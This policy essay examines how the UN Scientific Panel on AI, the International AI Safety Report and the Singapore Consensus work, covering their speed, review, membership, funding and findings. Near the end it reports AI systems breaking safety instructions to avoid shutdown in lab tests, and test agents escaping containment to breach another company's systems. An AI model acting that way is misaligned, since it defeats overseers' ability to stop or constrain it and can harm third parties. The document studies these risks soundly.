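The panel cites a study that measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can do, measured by the time a human programmer would need. According to the United Nations, that length has been doubling every four to seven months. Dividing an expert body's timetable by the doubling time gives the number of times that length may double while the body works.

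| Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| One year | 1.7 to 3 | 3 to 8 times |
| Three years (a biodiversity assessment) | 5 to 9 | 35 to 512 times |
| Six to seven years (an IPCC cycle) | 10 to 21 | About 1,200 to 2 million times |

The pace measured in 2025 was near the fast end of this range. In an October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that the best systems had gone from 18-minute tasks to tasks of over two hours in a year. That is at least 2.7 doublings, or one about every 4.4 months. Two more doublings would bring them to a full working day. In July 2026, the UN panel expected that agents would soon manage tasks of days or weeks. The best agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

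The last row of the table shows that an IPCC-style cycle would be far too long for statements about what AI agents can do, but it is not a forecast. If agents can do one-hour tasks today, 21 doublings would bring them to tasks of about two million hours, or roughly a thousand years of one person's work. Nobody could measure how long a human takes to do such a task.

The doubling figure counts a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time, which is good enough for a programmer who checks the result but not for someone running a hospital. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could reliably do tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This is still rapid growth, but from a much lower level. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear answers. There is weaker evidence of similar growth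 in using a computer by sight and in self-driving, where systems also started from a lower level.

Most importantly for a risk panel, the figure measures ability, not harm. An agent that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, because the danger also depends on who uses it, what it can connect to and how good the safeguards are.

Some findings about AI go out of date much faster than others. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, rose from about 26 per cent in August 2025 to 45 per cent by the time the UN panel reported. But the panel also found that AI developers serve only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages, and that will probably still be true when its next report comes out. A panel could reasonably update test scores every few months and spend a year or more on languages, jobs or children's wellbeing.

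### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for a faster report before the UN panel existed. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, they commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. The first full edition appeared 14 months later, in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio belongs to.

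The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, and the writers have full discretion over its content. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, but these members give only technical feedback. The writers consider this feedback and use it "where appropriate". No government can block a sentence, or add a footnote as Austria did to the IPCC's estimate for nuclear power.

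For the 2026 edition, specialists read the early chapters. A combined draft then went to the advisory panel, 30 civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could correct technical mistakes without having a vote on the text.

Thirty countries nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, including China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States or Russia. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries listed, whereas the UN AI panel has members from eight African countries. Nominating an adviser is also a weak form of support. The report does not represent any government's views and, unlike an IPCC summary, does not need governments' approval,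 so any government can easily disown it.

Even a yearly report proved too slow. Bengio wrote in October 2025 that AI could change significantly within months or even weeks, and introduced shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first update covered new training methods and their effects on a few risks. It had the same advisory panel as the full report but acknowledged comments from only five other people, while the 2026 edition had about 70 individual reviewers in addition to the organisations.

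The report is also narrow, and has become narrower. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the nearly 300-page first edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk, and argued that a reliable AI system is not necessarily a safe one. For example, a hospital can use accurate software badly if nobody has decided who checks its output. The 2026 edition partly answers this criticism with chapters on how institutions manage risk and how society can prepare for failures. But its writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, and expected the UN panel to cover the wider effects of AI. This was a sensible way to divide the work, though people in poorer countries may care more about the subjects left to the UN panel, which is slower.

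### The Singapore Consensus

An even quicker process produced agreement on the narrower question of which research would make AI safer. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore. They had a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and on research plans from companies and institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out in June, after several rounds of comments, and describes itself as a synthesis of points of "broad consensus".

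The group met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and published a new edition in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part. The new edition adds a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand AI failures, because attempts to prevent misuse had fallen short. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

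Rivals could agree quickly because they had to give up little. The participants excluded policy research and looked for work that companies could share without losing an advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. They could support better tests for dangerous abilities without accepting a limit on building AI. As with the seismologists who practised on earthquakes, a narrow and useful subject made agreement easier. But governments cannot learn from the consensus how dangerous AI is now, or what to do if the research comes too late.

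These reports also share people and sources. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN AI panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, which the panel cites for some of its main claims about testing and governance. Sharing work saves months, but a government should not treat agreement among the three reports as three separate confirmations.

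### Briefs, working groups and two tracks

The simplest remedy is to publish short briefs between the main reports. The UN AI panel released its first brief less than 12 weeks after its preliminary report, so agents' abilities had probably not yet doubled in that time. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Less scrutiny may be acceptable for a new test result, which other researchers can repeat. It is riskier for a judgement about children's mental health, where the evidence is harder to interpret and a mistake could influence laws.

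Standing working groups also save time, because the same people follow a subject continuously and do not have to start again for each report. The UN AI panel has seven such groups but few members to fill them, averaging fewer than six per group if each member joined only one. Members also have other jobs, so two or three meetings a week may be hard to keep up for three years.

Morse and colleagues anticipated this problem in their April 2025 proposal from Oxford. They wanted four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each, covering AI's capabilities and risks, its wider impacts, access to it, and its uses in development. A separate committee of the same size would lead the groups and write the annual report. The council above them would have 40 member states, and the work would proceed at three speeds.

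| Part | Meetings | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups | Every two weeks | Report on their subjects, update the reports six months later and write special reports when needed |
| Expert committee | Monthly | Combine the groups' findings into an annual report |
| Council of 40 states | Three times a year | Add footnotes of dissent, or change the annual report by a two-thirds vote |

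The best feature of this design is the order of publication. A working group would release its report as a preliminary draft as soon as its members approved it, before the expert committee commented or the council saw the annual report. Governments could later soften a sentence in the annual report, but anyone could compare it with the published draft. The IPCC's long chapters offer a similar check on its summaries, but they appear only every several years.

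Early publication also has drawbacks. Journalists would report the preliminary draft as the panel's finding, and few readers would notice a correction months later. Governments that disliked a draft could start lobbying before the experts had finished. The proposal also gives conflicting rules for how a working group would approve its reports, requiring a two-thirds majority in one place and consensus in another. Requiring consensus could let one member delay a report meant to be quick.

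The design would also need more money and people. It calls for up to 100 experts, two advisory councils for companies and civil society, and outside institutions to support the working groups. The UN AI panel has 40 experts and already depends on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation. In June, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings.

Morse and colleagues suggested that Britain's AI Security Institute help to run the group on capabilities and risks, so that the group's work could merge with the International AI Safety Report. This would have avoided duplication but given one government's institute a privileged role on the most contested subject. An informal division of labour has developed anyway, in which the safety report covers the most advanced systems and the UN panel covers AI's effects more broadly.

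Neither body has a slow political process in which governments discuss what the findings mean for their decisions. At a February 2026 discussion, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the safety report, said that a step was missing between scientific evidence and legislation, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). They suggested that scientists set out several possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing one. A separate group could do this after the evidence was published, so that disagreements over policy would not delay its publication.

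### The price of less review

The UN AI panel's preliminary report shows small signs of haste. Its reference list includes the same study of flattering chatbots twice in a row, and a passage on testing AI systems directs readers to the wrong section. Neither mistake affects a finding, but an outside reviewer might have caught both. The panel's website offers the full report in English and French, but only the executive summary is available in all six official UN languages. A ministry that works in Arabic or Spanish therefore gets the conclusions without most of the evidence.

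Review can also affect how strongly a report describes a danger. In July 2026 Casper and Mindermann wrote that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". That same month, the UN panel listed the extent of this risk among the matters on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Both statements can be true, because an attack may be possible even if nobody knows how likely it is. But a health minister could read the first as a warning to act at once and the second as a reason to wait. With more time, reviewers could have asked both groups how much evidence they had and what probability they had in mind.

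More review does not guarantee accuracy. Reviewers questioned the IPCC's mistaken date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, but the IPCC published it anyway. A short review in which someone has to answer each serious comment can work better than a long one in which comments can be ignored.

A panel could also offset the delay from an outside review by publishing more often. Suppose it drafts for three months and publishes once a year. Its newest evidence is three months old on publication and 15 months old just before the next report, an average of nine months. A three-month review would raise the average to 12 months, which adds between 0.4 and 0.8 of a doubling. Publishing every six months would bring the average back to nine months even with the review, though the panel would need enough staff to prepare two reports at once.

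The UN AI panel has time to try an outside review. Its next annual report is due ten months after the preliminary one, for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts. A review in early 2027 would be most useful for subjects that change more slowly, such as jobs and education, and the panel could cover the newest test scores in a brief.

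## How the UN AI panel was designed

Governments never agreed on how the UN AI panel should check its drafts, so the panel can decide for itself whether to add an outside review. They did agree on who may serve, which subjects are off limits and where to discuss the findings, mostly through compromises between richer and poorer countries.

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a separate forum for discussing AI policy. The General Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the negotiations that followed, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

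### Eight months of talks

The Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' bloc for which Oweke negotiated, wanted a panel similar to the IPCC. The G77's February 2025 *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* proposed a plenary of government representatives and a leadership committee elected by states, with independent scientists in the working groups. The bloc also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries. A month later, the G77 argued that the panel needed a "balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility" and rejected a selection committee.

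The richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and they could point to the IPCC's deadlock over its timetable. The G77's plan called for annual reports and quarterly digests, and a plenary that had to approve each of them would have struggled to keep up.

In May the two ambassadors proposed a compromise on appointments. States would elect ten members of a 20-person committee, the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten, and the committee would choose the panel, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. In June the ambassadors dropped the committee and shortened the text. They also required the panel's summary report to be non-prescriptive, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

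The G77 said it could not support the draft then under discussion, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation. On 17 July the ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", meaning it would stand unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The text changed again before August, so at least one government probably objected.

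The changes appear in successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) and in the final General Assembly resolution of the same title (2025).

| Provision | Second revision (June) | Third revision | Fourth revision (July) | Adopted text (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
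| Governments' nominations | Due consideration, alongside other nominations | Due consideration, alongside other nominations | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Briefings to the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Route to an agreement on AI policy | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact | A separate resolution | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

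The United Nations draft that made disclosure compulsory also barred UN employees from membership. The July draft left out nominations by governments, and the G77 got them restored in the final version. But the nominations need only be given "due consideration", so the Secretary-General does not have to choose any of the nominees. The G77 gave up the plenary, which would have been far more powerful.

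The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The G77 said it had been flexible but still wanted meaningful participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the policy forum and a strong intergovernmental framework. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

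The four-page resolution does not explain how members should select evidence, settle disagreements or decide when a colleague must withdraw from a discussion. Guterres told members at the panel's first meeting that they would establish their own working methods (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). This gave the scientists a lot of freedom, but since no government has agreed to those methods, any government that dislikes a finding can also attack the way the panel reached it.

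### Choosing forty people

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and chose about one applicant in 65. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The final list had 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regional groups.

Twelve members come from Europe, counting Russia and Turkey, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two members are American: Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor from the University of Colorado. Two is the most the rules allow from any country, and the United States has both places although it voted against the panel.

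Both Americans on the panel are academics, so the four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms must count towards other countries' limits. The nationality limit therefore does not restrict the influence of one country's companies. The affiliation limit is also weak because it applies to each employer separately, so 20 technology companies could in principle have filled the panel with two employees each.

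The United States had not objected when the Assembly created the panel. That same August morning, it demanded a recorded vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. It could have done the same with the AI resolution.

By February the US position had hardened. Lovelace, the US delegate, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", Euronews reported. She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about where its findings could lead, since the same resolution asks governments to look for common understandings on AI governance in 2027, although even those would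 not be binding.

The G77 supported the Secretary-General's list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Britain, which also voted in favour, said governments would use the panel's reports widely only if they trusted its independence and rigour, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

### What the panel must leave out

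The resolution limits the panel to "the non-military domain", the same limit the Global Digital Compact had set for digital policy in general. Military powers would probably have resisted a panel that studied their weapons, and governments were already discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere.

The boundary between military and non-military uses is hard to draw because it depends on who uses an AI system and why. A system that finds flaws in a hospital's software could help the hospital, a criminal gang or an army. At the General Assembly in June 2026, Bengio said that the panel had avoided purely military uses but would cover cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists, according to UN Transcripts. Russia had just reminded the co-chairs to stay within the non-military limit. The panel can therefore describe an ability that armies would value, but it cannot assess what might happen if they used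 it, or whether AI makes war more likely.

Governments also disagreed over what they wanted from the panel, even though they had all accepted that it would be non-prescriptive. At the June meeting, Uruguay asked on behalf of the G77 whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China also hoped for practical recommendations, while India warned the panel against "policy prescription". Bengio replied that the panel would not make recommendations.

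This still lets the panel study policies. Ressa told the meeting that members had discussed a brief on AI governance instruments and how well they work. The panel could report, for example, that developers disclosed more accidents after a country made reporting compulsory. It would overstep its mandate only if it told other countries to do the same.

### A separate place for policy

Governments discuss what to do about the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and includes a separate segment for ministers and other senior officials. The agenda can include safety, human rights, open-source software and help for countries with little AI capacity.

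The G77 had wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations, with a separate track led by governments. Instead, the two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, and governments do not have to endorse the summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also consult governments on priorities for international AI governance, in time for that year's review of the Compact. Developing countries got a place to discuss policy but no guarantee that the discussions would produce results.

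Bengio defended the division at a press briefing on 1 July. A reporter asked whether a panel that only described the science would be useful, since years of climate reports had not been enough to make governments act. Bengio answered that truth is different from preferences, such as values and wishes. "When they mix, the truth gets distorted", Bengio said, according to the United Nations, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa added that a report without recommendations would be usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

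The IPCC's history partly supports Bengio. In 2014, governments removed accurate IPCC figures on income groups, and no government can remove accurate material from the AI panel's reports. But the AI panel cannot count on the protection that government approval gives an IPCC summary.

The split also cannot keep preferences out of the panel's own work. Members chose the themes of their seven working groups by asking which subjects mattered most for policy, and the answer depends partly on values. At the July briefing, Ressa said that the report's strongest "directional claim" concerned online manipulation. She described regulating how systems persuade people, instead of policing individual posts, as the most urgent change in governance. Evidence can show that policing posts has failed, but to call another approach the most urgent, the panel must also judge which harms matter most.

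Bengio told reporters that both co-chairs took part in policy debates outside the UN. They are entitled to do so because they serve as individuals, but a government that dislikes their opinions could cite those opinions to cast doubt on the report.

### Pressure from governments

Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but the resolution says that the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during the 2027 review of the Compact. The panel's first full report is due in May 2027, a few months before the Assembly session that will conduct the review. Members who want the panel to survive could be tempted to avoid offending governments at that time. The G77 had argued against any review, and the June draft would have made one compulsory.

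The briefings to the Assembly give governments another way to put pressure on the panel, though only in public. In June 2026 the EU suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including jobs, education and cybersecurity. India wanted the panel to give equal attention to AI's benefits for developing countries, and France urged it not to be afraid to warn of dangers. The panel can ignore these requests, and outsiders can see which government made each one. Private pressure on a member who works for a state university or research institute would be much harder to detect.

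### Companies and donors

Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments widely agreed on the need to protect the panel from big technology companies. Oweke doubts that they have succeeded, because the panel includes four company employees and industry pays for so much AI research. Companies can therefore influence the panel through the evidence it reads as well as through its members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems but draws heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

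The *EU Statement* (2026) asked the co-chairs how they handled conflicts of interest and kept members' employers out of internal discussions. Ressa replied that members disclose their interests continually, that confidentiality rules apply, and that the panel strictly limits who can attend meetings or see documents. She said that when members suspect undue influence, they raise it with one another.

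These are sensible precautions, but outsiders cannot verify them. Tucker and colleagues noted in July that the panel had not published its members' declarations of interest, and compared it with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

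The AI panel could meet the IPCC's standard while keeping its members' disclosure forms private, if someone independent of the members checked them. The United Nations says in its FAQ that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but it does not mention a committee to check these disclosures or a rule for excluding a member from a discussion. Since the July critique, the panel does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy or rules of procedure, or to have responded directly to the critique.

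Some relevant interests are not commercial. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites. Tucker and colleagues argue, without questioning anyone's integrity, that the preliminary report gives much more space to the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks than to the harms of ordinary AI, and that this reflects the research of some prominent members. The most advanced systems may well deserve the attention, but the panel could have answered the criticism in advance by explaining how it ranked its subjects.

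The panel depends on voluntary contributions because governments gave it no new money and told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The resolution requires contributions to be public. The panel has named its donors, but Tucker and colleagues could not find the amounts, the conditions or how much came as services instead of cash.

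Spain's ambassador helped lead the negotiations, its government gave money, and Madrid hosted the April meeting at which members planned the report. Spain may simply have been generous, since the panel needed somewhere to meet, but a donor's name alone doesn't show whether the money came with conditions. Tucker and colleagues recommend a common fund, so that nobody can connect one government's donation with a particular piece of work. They also want the panel to publish meeting summaries and its responses to expert comments.

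The critics disclosed their own connections. Dignum had served on the High-Level Advisory Body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### The UN as an interested party

Governments also wanted to limit the UN's influence over the panel. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and control over digital policy, and some lobby governments to expand their mandates. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics. They were unwilling to let the UN's digital technology office run the panel's secretariat, so the resolution called for support from across the UN system.

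In practice, the head of that office, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and the three bodies that reviewed the applications also supply its staff. According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat may also give the panel "substantive support" if asked, which goes beyond the administrative role Oweke describes. People who search for studies or prepare drafts can influence a report without a vote on it. In June, Britain asked how panel members and non-members had shared the drafting. Ressa said the members drafted collectively and support staff had "clear and limited roles", but she did not describe those roles.

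A brief on governance instruments would test these arrangements, because it could hardly ignore UNESCO's own recommendation on AI ethics. If UNESCO staff helped to gather the evidence, they would be helping to judge their own organisation's work. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the secretariat and the science. The panel could start by having staff from other agencies, or researchers outside the UN, collect the evidence on UNESCO for this brief.

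## What the UN AI panel has agreed so far

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have agreed on two texts, the preliminary report of July 2026 and a thematic brief that September. These are the best evidence so far on whether the experts can assess AI together. The panel's web page for the report gives one central warning, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, but the report itself is more mixed. The members were sure of some things, hedged others, and admitted that they could not yet answer several questions that governments care about.

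### Sixty meetings and six weeks of writing

The members first met on 3 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Guterres told them then that they had only a few months to deliver an assessment. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the United Nations, Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written the text in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May. Three staff members of the UN University helped edit and draft the text, and answered to the panel on content.

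The report briefly covers many subjects, from crop forecasts to chatbots. It has 386 numbered references, while the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science alone cites more than 14,000 works.

The members' disclaimer about broad consensus reuses the High-Level Advisory Body's odd phrase "broad, but not unilateral", so readers can infer little from the wording about how the members reached agreement.

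### What the members were sure of

The members did not use a confidence scale like the IPCC's, so readers have to judge from the wording how sure the members were. The table sorts some of the main findings in the United Nations text.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stated firmly | AI's abilities are improving quickly. A few firms and countries dominate its development. AI serves most languages poorly. Nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. |
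| Hedged | The gap between abilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". AI may narrow skill gaps between workers but widen gaps between firms and countries. |
| Listed as evidence gaps | Productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, environmental costs, the supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and long-term effects on people and societies |
| Left out | Military uses, policy recommendations, and the probability of losing control of AI |

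Most of the firm findings rest on counts or measurements. For example, private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Members who disagree about where AI is heading can still accept such numbers. The hedged findings are mostly about the future. Most of the evidence gaps concern the size of effects that researchers have only begun to measure.

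### Control, jobs and biological weapons

The members agreed to their most alarming language on AI agents. They wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. They called agents a "step change" for governance and warned that the risk of losing control grows significantly as agents gain autonomy.

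The report describes methods of control as "lacking" in its executive summary but uses the weaker "underdeveloped" in its section on governance. The only source it cites for "underdeveloped" is a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. A paper from that year can show that researchers have long worried about this problem, but not how much progress they have made since.

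Agreement was also easier because much of what the members agreed on was negative. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept that science offers no guarantee of control. The optimist may still think the danger is tiny, much as people fly without a guarantee that the plane will land safely. The members did not give a probability, which would have required optimists and pessimists to settle their disagreement about how large the danger is.

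The members had conflicting studies on jobs. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members treated the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects in countries with different institutions. That is plausible, but the researchers' choice of age groups or methods could also explain some of the difference. The members were more careful in their list of evidence gaps, where they wrote that current research allows no clear conclusion about AI's effects on the labour market.

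Forecasts for the whole economy vary even more. The most cautious estimates in the report are that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while others are that GDP will be 5 to 7 per cent higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold and wages fall sharply.

A footnote in the report helps explain why experts disagree so much. It describes a survey in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters made predictions under different assumptions about AI progress. Their forecasts mostly didn't converge even when they all assumed the same pace. According to the footnote, this means the main disagreement is about how labour markets will absorb AI rather than how fast AI will improve.

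At the launch, Bengio gave reporters nearly the opposite explanation, saying that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different expectations about where AI is going. One survey doesn't prove him wrong, but the question is still open, and a journalist who attended the briefing without reading the footnote would have heard only his explanation, presented as settled.

The executive summary also changes a finding about jobs. In the section on the economy, the members wrote that roughly 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives the figure as "over 60%", changes 1940 to 1945 and leaves out the country. A minister who reads only the summary could think the figure applies to the whole world.

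The members agreed on much less about biological misuse. They wrote that studies show AI steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use a bioengineered agent, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood. They cited none of these studies, although they gave sources for many less serious claims.

The panel's mandate covers only non-military matters, so its members decided that it excludes chemical and biological misuse wherever a military is involved. They can assess the threat from a lone extremist or a criminal group but not from a state weapons programme, which would have far more money and expertise. Health officials preparing for an engineered outbreak would need to consider both threats.

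### A floor or a centre?

Ressa said at the launch that the members were at least as concerned as the report suggests, because it contains only "the minimum we all agree on". When 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, she told reporters, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

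She was describing two different things, the centre of the group's views and the minimum that every member accepts. If five members rate a danger at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 out of 10, the centre is 5 but the minimum is 2. If the panel wrote towards the centre, some members signed a text that rates the danger higher than they do. The disclaimer allows for this, since a member need not endorse every point. Nobody would need a disclaimer if the text included only what every member accepted.

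The two co-chairs have gone further in their own statements than the panel did in its report. In the press release, Bengio said that science offers no guarantee against a catastrophe caused by AI, whether a system acts by itself or people misuse it, as Xinhua reported. Ressa warned that if the world stays on its present course, humanity "will fail to realize the gains" that AI promises, whereas the panel's members had jointly written only that the gains are not automatic. Bengio also told reporters that some people in AI companies expect AI to match the best human AI researchers, and so perhaps begin to improve itself, in as little as 18 months to two years. The report does not include that estimate.

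Elsewhere the text goes further than a minimum agreed position should. In one section, the members wrote without qualification that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections. In a box 15 pages later, they acknowledged that some experts see AI interference in recent elections and others contest it. They also wrote that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems", with no hedge in that sentence. Bengio, the co-chair, was more cautious at the launch, though he is not known for playing down the risks. He called this "just one plausible scenario" and said he was agnostic about it.

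Seven working groups drafted the report in six weeks, so some of this is probably uneven editing. Even so, a government can't assume that every sentence in the report is a minimum position shared by all 40 members.

### Where did the disagreement go?

The members describe their mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. A week after the launch, Tucker and colleagues objected that the members had documented only the consensus, and a "smoothed broad consensus" at that. They argued that 40 experts from many disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that such a panel is valuable because it lets readers see where. The disclaimer means that members don't have to endorse every point, but the critics misquoted it as meaning that no member does.

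Others admired the same text. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the experts for reaching a high degree of consensus in a very short time and for openly listing what they did not know. The Shanghai university had some reason to be pleased, as the panel has two Chinese members and the report pays attention to Chinese open models, both of which it highlighted. But it was right to value the list of gaps, which a panel that wanted to look authoritative could have left out.

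A list of gaps does not answer the objection, though, because a gap is something nobody knows, not something informed people confidently disagree about. Governments can fund research to fill a gap, but they may have to plan for two possible futures if experts are split.

The members did document some disagreements, such as those over economic forecasts and elections. These are disputes among outside experts, which are arguably all that the mandate requires the members to cover. But they wrote little about the best-known dispute in the field, over how likely advanced AI is to escape human control and how soon. Bengio told reporters that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, but that there was no evidence for this. The members could have included that view and the evidence against it. Instead they wrote that progress has not slowed, which is accurate but doesn't tell readers that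 some researchers disagree.

Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish how it assesses evidence, what counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. When members disagree, the panel would present the competing views side by side, with the basis for each and calibrated wording for the strength of the evidence. On jobs, it would move the survey finding out of its footnote and explain which members find the American data more convincing than the Danish, and why.

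The members could also try expert elicitation, which some of the IPCC's critics prefer to consensus. After finishing a report, each could privately give a probability for, say, 20 important claims, and the panel could publish all 800 answers without names. If 30 members put the chance of some disaster at 2 per cent and ten put it at 40 per cent, a government could see from the full set of answers that a quarter of the panel was very worried. It could not see that from the sentence "there is no guarantee against it", or from the average of 11.5 per cent, which none of the members believes.

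Anonymity would matter because some members work for companies or state institutions that might resent their answers. Governments could still quote whichever group suited them, but they can already choose between the co-chairs' warnings and the more cautious parts of the text.

### A brief in ten weeks

In July the panel listed subjects for possible thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and governance instruments. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, instead assessed an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI breached another company's systems.

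The breach took place from 11 to 13 July, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The panel published on 21 September, ten weeks after the breach ended, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York. It saved some time by releasing an "advance unedited version". The members also had much less to examine than in the spring, when they covered the whole field instead of one event.

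Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tried to separate what had happened from what it might foreshadow. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release for the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the release, the members do not predict a severe loss of control, but they also do not treat their uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

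The members found that the agents had together pursued a goal their developers never gave them, and that several safeguards had failed at once. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, they distinguished this from ordinary error. A system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request usually improves as it becomes more competent, but one with an unwanted goal may become more dangerous, because better planning helps it reach that goal.

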